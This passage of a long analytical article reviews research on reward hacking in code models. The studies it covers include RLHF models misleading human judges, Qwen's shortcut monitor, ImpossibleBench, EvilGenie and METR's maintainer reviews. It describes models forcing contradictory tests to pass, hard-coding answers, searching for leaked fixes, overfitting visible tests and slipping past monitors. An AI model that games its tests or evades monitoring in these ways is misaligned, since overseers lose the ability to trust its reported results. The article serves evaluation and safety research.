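and subtracting the second from the first leaves $c(2t-1)$, in which $f$ no longer appears. Approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so this difference barely moved. Since $c$ barely moved either, $t$ must have stayed about the same. Out of every 100 programs the students approved about 14 more than before, and nearly all of the additional ones were wrong.

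Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after the training. A statistical test on their individual error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so the evidence is moderately strong. The test accounts only for chance in which students took part. The study compares one trained model with one starting model, and a second training run might have given a larger or smaller effect.

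To check whether the weak reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained the model again and rewarded it only for programs that passed all the APPS tests. Students judged the results on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved this time, and false positives rose much less than under the two-test reward. The students' confidence also matched the facts more closely. This control is the most valuable part of the design because only the reward differed.

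### Fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow

Wen and colleagues looked into why the students missed more errors. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a student's tests, even though the model had never been given those tests. This is to be expected after training on simple tests, because simple tests are much alike. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

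The third reason is that the code was harder to read. The trained model's wrong programs contained fewer helper functions (small functions that each do one part of the work) and had higher cyclomatic complexity. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs often passed.

One published pair of programs shows the difference. The problem gives a list of 1s and −1s and several stretches of that list. For each stretch, the program must decide whether the whole list can be rearranged so that the numbers in that stretch add up to zero. The starting model put this decision in a short function called `check`, which looks at the two ends of the stretch. A reader can quickly see that this is wrong. If the list is −1, 1, 1 and the stretch covers all of it, the ends cancel out and the function reports success, but three such numbers can't add up to zero.

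The trained model's program has no helper functions. It sorts the questions, works through them with a loop inside a loop, and keeps a counter that it never uses. It also stores each question's original position but never uses it to put the answers back in order. A reader has to trace the loops to find these serious faults. The student accepted the program, which passed every test the student wrote. On the full set of APPS tests, it passed 26.8%, while the readable program passed 58.3%.

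Wen and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and it isn't fully typical. In two other pairs they published, the trained model's program passed more of the APPS tests than the starting model's (26.8% versus 0%, and 44.7% versus 34.2%).

The two measures of structure also overlap. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decision points plus one, so a function with two decisions has a complexity of 3. Merging two such functions gives one function with four decisions and a complexity of 5. Removing helper functions therefore raises complexity per function even when the program makes the same decisions, so the two findings may largely reflect the same change.

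A more important limit is that both measurements cover only incorrect programs, while people maintain code that works or that they believe works. The incorrect programs became more tangled, and some would have ended up in a project because a reviewer approved them, but the experiment doesn't show that correct programs became harder to maintain.

The results suggest what could happen if developers used approval from such reviewers as the reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that tidy and tangled programs are each correct 40% of the time and that reviewers approve 70% of correct programs in either form. They approve 30% of wrong programs if the code is tidy and 48% if it is tangled. Reviewers would then approve tidy code 46% of the time ($0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3$) and tangled code about 57% of the time. Tidy programs would have to be correct 67% of the time to match that rate. This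 reward would put readable code at a disadvantage because its errors are easier to find. The calculation assumes that readability alone explains the difference in false positives, which Wen and colleagues did not test separately.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this work but found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article for the ICLR conference's blog track, they argue that bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. The original paper had presented its setup as standard, and much of its importance depended on that.

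Their main objections concern the question-answering half. The model had to answer questions about long stories, but the training program cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but couldn't check whether it was correct. Training under these conditions could still make the model more persuasive, but could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

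| Objection | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The model received a shortened task | Yes, and 86–88% of the stories lacked the necessary information | Yes, for roughly 30–35% of the tasks |
| The reward could not check the answer | Yes | No, because the tests ran the program |
| A limit on output could have changed the form of the answer | Not raised | Yes, at 384 tokens |
| The critics trained a new model | Yes, for one of the two reward models | No |

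For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training program cut off task descriptions after 384 tokens, so the model had to solve longer problems without having read them in full. Its own programs also had to fit into 384 tokens. If a modular solution needed 420 tokens and a compact one needed 370, the modular one would be cut off and fail its tests. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit could have led the model to write denser code that people find harder to read. A longer version of their article, posted online in December 2025, adds that a model with only part of the description might write more complicated programs to cover cases it can't rule out.

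This could instead explain the missing helper functions, because defining and calling a function takes extra tokens. It explains the published pair of programs less well. The tangled program has 24 lines and the readable one has 16, so the trained model wasn't saving space, at least on that problem.

The critics reran only the question-answering experiment, using the reward model trained on general human preferences and no human evaluators. With the original code, they reproduced the original result, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

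They also ran the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories restored. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but the choice of model or the wording of the prompts must have mattered too. The cause is therefore less certain than their summary suggests. The original result is still not robust, since the effect disappears with a slightly newer model and a different prompt.

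Chandna and colleagues accept the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user reactions. But they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. They are even more cautious about programming, writing in the longer version that they would be somewhat surprised if the problems they found explained most of the effect.

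That version also contains a reply from Wen and colleagues, who call the trained models "model organisms", meaning models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. They say that they built flaws into the reward on purpose but never rewarded the model for deceiving people. They left the story out of the reward model's input, they say, because real judges often lack the time to read a long text. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that smaller companies may have to do the same. They concede that people can disagree about where "unintended" behaviour begins. The reply is a reasonable defence of studying flawed rewards but a weaker defence of the paper, which did not mention the shortened inputs and criticised earlier studies for using rewards designed to fail.

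### How much of the programming result survives

The students judged real programs without knowing where they came from, and they approved more of the wrong ones after the model was trained. A bug in the training software could change the explanation for this result, but not the result itself.

The control run gives some reason to attribute the rise in false positives to the two-test reward. False positives rose much less in that run, which probably used the same limits on input and output. If it did, the 384-token limit could explain the difference only by interacting with the weak tests.

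The case is weaker for readability. Wen and colleagues published approval and error rates for the control run but no counts of helper functions or decision points, so nobody knows whether a reward for passing all the tests would have produced tidier programs. The drop in readability could come from the weak tests, the token limit, or the kind of drift towards a single format that Zhao and colleagues observed. The experiment is decent evidence that RL with a reward for passing tests can go along with less readable code, but poor evidence that human feedback causes it, because the programming model never received any.

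Part of this gap would be easy to close. The trained model is public, on a page titled *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so anyone could have it solve the APPS problems and count the helper functions in its correct programs. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the token limit, someone would have to train the model again with both rewards and a higher token limit.

### What people prefer when they compare code

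The students only had to decide whether a program was correct. In ordinary RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, so their taste in code can also affect the reward. If most programmers preferred modular code, a reward model could learn to favour it.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected such choices from 73 experts on 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem and differed mainly in one respect, such as the amount of commenting or whether the code was split into functions. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option.

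Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. For comparison, if both had picked one of the six points at random, they would have differed by

$$\frac{1}{36}\sum_{j=0}^{5}\sum_{k=0}^{5}|j-k| = \frac{70}{36} \approx 1.94$$

The average difference was 1.93 for commenting, 1.81 for modularity, 1.67 for computational complexity (how quickly running time and memory use grow with the input) and 1.49 for readability. Real ratings are unlikely to spread evenly over the scale, so the figure for random ratings is only a rough guide. The experts weren't necessarily careless, since each may have firm, consistent tastes that the others don't share. In a separate survey of 25 software engineers, Mokhova and colleagues found that the importance of all four qualities depended on the requirements of the company or project.

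A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices would learn little about modularity from ratings like these. If about half the experts prefer helper functions and half prefer one block of code, the model will predict nearly the same score for both, and which one training favours will depend on other differences between the programs.

But the experts were rating short programs that they would never have to change. Splitting a fifteen-line program into functions brings little benefit, and some people will reasonably see it as clutter. An open model, CodeGemma-7B, wrote the modular versions from simpler originals, so the experts may have reacted to other features of its code as well as to modularity. They might agree much more about a program of several thousand lines, especially after working on it for a month.

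Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, studied preferences on a much larger scale. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site had more than 800,000 votes on coding questions, which it turns into a rating for each model. The researchers asked whether those ratings follow correctness or something else. As the alternative they measured how well each model obeys explicit rules about the form of its code, such as a maximum number of branches per function, a maximum line length or a particular style of documentation. They combined the two measures into one score,

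$$\alpha \cdot \text{rules obeyed} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{tests passed}$$

and looked for the value of $\alpha$ at which the score agreed best with the ratings. On everyday programming tasks the best value was 0.4 when they compared the scores themselves and 0.7 when they compared only the order of the models. A mixture always did better than either measure alone. Obeying rules was the better single predictor on everyday tasks, and passing tests was the better one on contest problems.

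The difference between 0.4 and 0.7 suggests that the exact weights aren't very reliable. LMArena's default ratings also correct for answer style, such as length and formatting, though Zhong and colleagues report the same pattern without that correction. The result suggests that voters care about more than whether code runs, but it doesn't show that they reward maintainable code. The study compares whole models, and a model that obeys a limit on branches when asked probably follows other instructions well too. Voters may have been rewarding that general ability to follow instructions without looking at the branches.

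In the same experiments, models followed rules about the form of their code more often when the user sent the rules after the program was written, but they solved fewer tasks. When a prompt for an everyday task included five such rules, the share of tasks the models solved fell by 5.76% on average, relative to the same prompt without rules. When the user instead let the model write the program first and then sent the five rules one at a time, the share fell by 9.31%. The share of tasks on which the models followed every rule was 3 to 4.5 points higher with these follow-up requests than with the rules in the original prompt.

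## Training on passing tests

Votes and complaints vary from person to person and take time to collect. Tests take few resources to run and give a definite result, so developers use them for most RL on code that can run. Ordinary tests can't assess how a web page looks, so Qwen uses a different judge for web pages. Researchers have studied the reward for passing tests more closely than any other. Some changed the reward during training, and others changed what a trained agent could do with the tests.

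### From a pull request to a reward

*The Verification Horizon* describes a pipeline that turns an accepted pull request into a training task. The pipeline checks that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. If either check fails, an agent repairs the setup. These checks cover only two versions of the code, and training will produce many others.

Suppose the pull request fixed a calendar program that rejected 29 February 2024, and the test checks whether the program now accepts that date. A program that accepts 29 February in every year also passes, which is a false positive. If the test also requires exact wording for an error message, it may produce a false negative by failing a correct program.

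False positives make wrong code more likely, and false negatives make correct code less likely. In GRPO, the size of the damage depends on the other attempts. If a share $p$ of the attempts at a task pass, each pass has the advantage

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This equals 1 if half of the attempts pass and 3 if only one in ten does. A false positive therefore has the strongest effect on a task that almost no attempt passes. The advantage of a failure is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so a false negative has the strongest effect when nearly all the other attempts pass.

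The two errors can also combine. If the tests require something that the description leaves out, honest attempts keep failing. The only attempt that earns a reward may be one that copied the expected answer from the tests, and training reinforces it unusually strongly.

Qwen tries to remove such tasks before training. A language model explores the project and judges whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. The researchers compared these judgments with human labels, using a score out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and misses. The best set-up for judging clarity scored 94.67. A different set-up was best at judging whether the tests matched the description, but it scored only 81.19. This is harder to judge because the model has to work out what the tests check.

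There were far more faulty tasks among those a Qwen model never solved than among those it solved often. So a task with no passes may be broken rather than hard. When Qwen trained a model on the filtered tasks, the model did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified.

### Training with and without a monitor

An agent can also cause a false positive itself, for example by finding the original fix or changing the tests. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still found shortcuts, so the team added a monitor to the training.

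The monitor reads the full trajectory, including the commands, the files the agent opened and the pages it visited. It compares them with a list of suspicious patterns and lowers the reward for the steps that match. Periodically, another agent reviews recent trajectories, especially those that passed or set off the monitor, and adds any new shortcut to the list.

Qwen trained its Qwen-Turbo model with and without the monitor and tested both versions on the three SWE-bench benchmarks. These are the averages:

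| Share of all attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Used a shortcut that the monitor recognises | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed, with such a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total (sum of the two rows above) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model without the monitor had a total pass rate almost eight points higher, so a developer who looked only at that number would have preferred it. But over 40% of its passes involved a shortcut, and on SWE-bench Verified more than half did.

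Simple arithmetic explains how the pass rate can rise while honest performance falls. Let $h$ be the share of attempts that use a shortcut, $s$ the chance that such an attempt passes, and $c$ the chance that any other attempt passes. Then

$$\text{all passes} = hs + (1-h)c \qquad \text{clean passes} = (1-h)c$$

In the run without the monitor, $s$ was about 0.76 (28.57 divided by 37.76) and $c$ about 0.65. Because $s$ is larger than $c$, every increase in $h$ raises the total pass rate and lowers the clean pass rate. With these values, an agent that uses shortcuts in 10% of attempts passes 66% of the time in total and 58% cleanly. At 38%, it passes 69% in total but only 40% cleanly. Qwen's training curves show the same pattern, in that the raw pass rate could keep rising as more of the successes relied on shortcuts, and the clean rate of the unmonitored run dropped sharply late in training.

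Most of the 20-point gain in clean passes probably came from the model attempting the actual work more often, not from it becoming a much better programmer. Attempts without a recognised shortcut passed 61% of the time in the monitored run and 65% in the unmonitored run. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mainly on hard tasks.

This is good evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, since the two runs differed in whether the monitor corrected the reward. Its main weakness is that the same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts. A model can lower the count by avoiding shortcuts or by using ones the monitor doesn't recognise.

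Such monitors miss some reward hacks. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 artificial trajectories, about half of which contained a reward hack. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% when it judged each trajectory alone and 63% when it could compare several. The hacks were deliberately subtle, so a monitor may do better on ordinary ones. Still, some of Qwen's apparently clean passes may contain unnoticed shortcuts.

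Cursor ran into the same problem with Composer 2.5. Some of its training tasks start from a working project with many tests. An agent deletes a feature, and the model has to rewrite it, with the tests as the reward. As the model improved, it learned to reconstruct missing details from files that other tools had left behind. Cursor's monitoring agents found these cases.

Cursor has also measured how much known fixes inflate benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting scored 91.16% under standard conditions and 82.03% under strict ones. The gap between the two scores was larger for newer models, though generally smaller for GPT models. On SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap.

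A retrieved fix is the maintainers' own code, so it is probably as easy to maintain as the rest of the project. The harm comes later, when a user asks for something new and there is no finished version to retrieve. Fitting code to particular tests, by contrast, affects the code itself.

### Code that fits only the visible tests

Qwen also counted how often this happened. In an automatic review of Qwen-Turbo's attempts at training tasks, 30.00% showed overfitting to visible tests, meaning that the agent wrote code to suit the tests it could see instead of the general problem. These attempts succeeded 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. Since the second figure includes the first group, the other attempts must have succeeded about 63.6% of the time:

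$$\frac{59.99 - 0.30 \times 51.62}{0.70} \approx 63.6$$

The real gap is therefore about 12 points, and RL should discourage a habit that passes less often. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution made up only 4.32% of the total, but they succeeded more often (72.34% of the time), so training should make them more common.

But these figures pool easy and hard tasks, which can hide what training rewards. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task, all honest, and nine pass. On a hard task, it makes four honest attempts, which all fail, and six overfitted attempts, of which two pass. Over both tasks, 33% of the overfitted attempts pass, compared with 64% of the honest ones. Yet only overfitted attempts earned a reward on the hard task, so training makes overfitting more likely there. Qwen's figures are consistent with this pattern, but also with the possibility that overfitting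 doesn't help attempts pass.

An overfitted program can be hard to extend. It may handle the tested cases separately and lack the rule that connects them, so the next developer has to work out that rule before adding anything. Qwen didn't measure whether the monitored model wrote code that was easier to change, and its monitor mainly targeted the use of outside information.

### Similar ability, different habits

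A more capable agent might use more shortcuts just because it can find more of them. To measure such habits, Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, analysing logs and speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution, but the agent could also save work, for instance by skipping a required check. Four of the results show that ability explains little:

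| Model | Tasks solved | Attempts with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

The two DeepSeek models make the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to RL. The 95% confidence interval for the shortcut rate was 0.1% to 2.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, which had the higher rate in all four groups of tasks.

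Thaman rightly calls this comparison observational. R1-Zero had more RL than V3, but it also wasn't trained on the examples of good behaviour, and either difference could explain the result. RL doesn't always lead to a high rate, since Claude Opus 4.5 was also trained with RL and did not have a high rate.

Every model took shortcuts more often when the tasks were harder. Thaman made the tasks harder by adding data and tightening limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The shortcut rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. In longer chains of tasks, shortcuts became much more common at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. Closing off the known shortcuts reduced the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models still solved almost as many tasks (82.8%, down from 83.2%).

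In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight recent models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. The models could read files and propose a fix. Gui had removed all later versions of the code and blocked internet access, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one on some tasks, either in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine. More models tended to search on harder tasks, and none searched on two of the easier ones.

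Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut by training in environments that leaked the answer, where searching for it worked, and then kept searching where it was useless. Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same tasks as a baseline. It did nothing that Gui regards as cheating, so a strong model can evidently work without the habit.

The explanation is plausible, but Gui trained no models and could only infer how others had trained theirs. A model could also have learned from ordinary text that benchmarks are often built from public projects, and then guessed that the fix might be nearby. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned this way about how people set up benchmarks. The published tables record only whether a behaviour appeared in any of the three runs, so they can't show how often it occurred.

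A direct test requires training a model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used RL to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Before and after the training, they gave it different problems whose tests contradicted the description, so that it could pass only by ignoring the description. It passed 3% of these problems before the training and 38% afterwards. On larger software projects and short text tasks, its cheating rose only slightly.

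The researchers had also taught some copies of the model written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. During the same RL, these copies also learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. But on text tasks unlike those in training, they cheated less than the original model did after the same RL.

This supports Gui's claim that a reward can teach a shortcut that the model later uses on unfamiliar problems. But Khursheed and colleagues used a small model and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the 38% figure is weak evidence about commercial assistants.

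### What instructions change

The contradictory problems came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests in existing coding tasks. Either one test expects a wrong answer, or two tests expect different answers for the same input. The researchers told the agents to follow the task description, so every pass counts as cheating.

The second version is the cleaner measure because no sensible program can satisfy two tests that contradict each other. In the first version, a single test disagrees with the description, and a programmer might reasonably suspect that the description is out of date.

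Small changes in the conditions had large effects on GPT-5, the strongest model in the study. All the figures below come from tasks with two tests that contradict each other.

| What changed | Type of task | Forced passes before | Forced passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Single functions | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Larger projects | 66% | 54% |
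| Added option to hand the task back to a person | Larger projects | 54% | 9% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop if a test was wrong and explain the problem. With these instructions, o3 still forced a pass in 33% of cases. Only leaving out the request to pass all the tests made little difference, since GPT-5 and o3 forced a pass more than 85% of the time with or without that request.

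The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so training alone doesn't determine how often it cheats. GPT-5 could recognise and report a contradiction, but often did so only when the instructions made clear that reporting it was an acceptable way to finish. Rewarding a model only for passing tests gives it no reason to stop and report a bad one. That may be why the instructions had to mention reporting, although Zhong and colleagues did not test where the tendency came from.

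The option to hand the task back reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for the models in the experiment, but they also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their normal performance and prevented some of the cheating. Allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% on average, and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

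Developers now publish similar figures. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when told not to. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The newer model cheated less and the instruction reduced its cheating more, but one in five is still a high rate for a model told not to cheat.

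Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes further progress. According to its summary, the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task. Both habits are related to forcing tests to pass, but neither is a measure of it.

Few real tasks are deliberately impossible, but some have faulty tests by accident. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used 154 difficult programming problems, nine of which turned out to have tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote answers to particular tests into its program on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so on three of the nine and three of the 145, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of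 the nine and none of the 145.

Nine problems is a very small sample, but the pattern was the same for all three agents. It gives developers a second reason to remove faulty tasks from training. These tasks penalize correct code, and they may also be where a model gets the most practice at writing special cases.

Claude Code also wrote partial solutions to 20.7% of the sound problems, using a rule of thumb that worked for many of the tests but didn't solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues had kept some tests hidden to catch such programs, but three of the programs passed the hidden tests too. Hidden tests therefore help only if they differ enough from the visible ones.

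### When the agent can run the tests

Programmers usually share tests with their colleagues, and agents benefit from seeing them too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents that could see the tests for earlier requests in a project with agents that couldn't. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often on the next request when they could see the earlier tests. Those tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing behaviour and showed which names and conventions the project used. The tests for the new request stayed hidden, so the agents couldn't tailor their code to them.

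The outcome was different when agents could run the tests that decided their score. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to rebuild an interactive table in another web framework. The task called for a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse, and explicitly ruled out a single large demo. The agent used either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. In 12 of the 18 runs, it could run all 222 tests any number of times, but it saw only their names and results.

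| Result | No access to the tests (6 runs) | Access to the tests (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 148 to 189 | 221 or 222 in eleven runs, 161 in one |
| Runs with part of the library missing or unused | 0 | 7 |
| Claude runs with the file needed to publish the library | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests that Claude wrote itself | 10 or 11 files per run | None |

Only one run with access to the tests scored low, a GPT-5.5 run that never used them. In the other runs the agents scored almost perfectly, but often by putting the behaviour into the demo program that the tests controlled rather than the library. To confirm this, the researchers switched off the library's code for resizing columns. One GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29 resizing tests because its demo didn't use that code. A Claude version whose demo did use the library failed 12 of the 29 tests after the same change.

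The zero in the table needs some caution because the tests could run only on a demo, and none of the agents without access built one in which the behaviour could appear. But all six of their libraries contained the four main functions that the researchers checked. With access, the library lacked at least one of the four in three runs. Claude also stopped writing its own tests and the publishing file in every run with access, including the four in which its library was complete and in use.

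In half of the runs with access to the tests, the prompt included a warning that the tests were an aid to development, not the goal. The warning helped Claude, which kept its library in use in all three runs with it, compared with one of three without it. But GPT-5.5 left parts of its library unused in both runs where it had the warning and used the tests.

With only three runs for each combination, these counts are rough. But the comparison varies access to the tests while keeping the model and the task the same, so it supports a causal claim about the effect of that access during use. It can't show where the habit came from, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether RL on tests produced it.

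Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what a later developer would face. The libraries from runs without access failed 33 to 74 tests, but a developer could finish them and use them in other programs. One GPT-5.5 run with access produced a single 1,758-line file that passed 221 tests but contained no library. To use the same table in a second program, a developer would first have to separate it from the demo.

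## Test-passing code reviewed by project maintainers

Maintainers decide which changes go into a project and have to maintain the code they accept, so they may reject code that passes every test. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often this happens. Four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents, and the researchers didn't tell them who or what had written each one.

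Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library. One works on Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The tasks were 95 bug reports and feature requests from these projects, all part of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agents used five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

### How the review worked

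METR uploaded each patch (the set of edits in a pull request) to a private copy of the project on GitHub. The maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready. Maintainers saw the same issue several times with different patches, which could have made them stricter or more lenient, so METR spread the patches over several rounds. It found no sign that the round affected the decisions.

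Hiding the code's source matters because some maintainers judge AI code by its origin. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes cases where maintainers closed a pull request just because it looked AI-generated. METR's blinding was imperfect, though, because AI code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human change from years ago.

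The main analysis uses only reviews of patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. All of these passed the tests, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the human changes 90% ready on average, and mostly wanted a final improvement to the ones they rejected. Reviewers differ about which improvements are essential.

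METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning they accept its patches half as often as the human ones.

Dividing by 0.68 treats all the noise as good code that reviewers refuse. Reviewers can also accept bad code. Let $g$ be the share of patches that are good and $b$ the chance that a reviewer accepts a bad one. Then

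$$\text{acceptance rate} = 0.68\,g + b\,(1-g)$$

With $b = 0$, as in METR's method, an acceptance rate of 34% gives $g = 50\%$. With $b = 0.1$, it gives 41%, so the adjustment may overstate the agents' performance. It could also understate it if maintainers recognised some of the human changes and accepted them more readily because of that.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Given sampling error, it could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be as low as 42% or as high as 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

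### A gap of 24 points

After the adjustment, the agents scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. The standard error was 2.7, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published counts imply that the agents passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their code on about 21% of the tasks, or a little over 30% after the adjustment.

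METR's summary says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. LeadDev, a site for software managers, put the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the figures before the adjustment.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 the true difference could be zero. The result also depends heavily on which patches and models are included (standard errors in brackets):

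| Data used | Average gap, in points | How much faster the automated score rose, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All patches, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All patches, not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best available at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

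The gap is large in every row, but the trend reverses for scikit-learn. Only one person reviewed pytest, so its high figure may reflect that reviewer as much as the code.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. A 24-point gap in scores can produce a difference this large. For example, if a model's success rate falls by 10 points each time the task doubles in length, a grader that is 25 points stricter shortens the time horizon by two and a half doublings, or a factor of almost six. The time horizon estimates are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks.

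### Why maintainers refused the patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing code. It might be of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. It might break something elsewhere in the project. Or it might pass the tests without solving the problem, which is the kind of false positive that can also mislead a model in training. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes the researchers as saying that these false positives made up "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals.

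The reasons for rejection varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote working code that they rejected only for its quality. More complaints about quality can therefore be a sign of progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

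The analysis includes 61 test-passing patches from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a reward based on these tests would have rated the two models almost equally. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality, and its time horizon by their standard was 2 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for Sonnet 4.5.

### Two versions of the same function

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) shows agents' code next to the human version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis, and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the results and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

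Only four of those 15 had passed the tests:

| Problem | Patches with the problem, out of the four that passed |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 |
| Core function wrong | 1 |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to write a change from scratch, so the agent still saved work if the reviewers' rough estimates are right. The acceptance rate here is not comparable with the 2026 study's, because the changes here were much larger (over 500 lines on average, compared with 17) and the agent had to supply tests and documentation.

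One of the stdlib tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any visible character. A family emoji, for example, looks like one character but consists of several joined together. The agent's function passed all the tests, and the reviewer considered it functionally identical to the human-written one.

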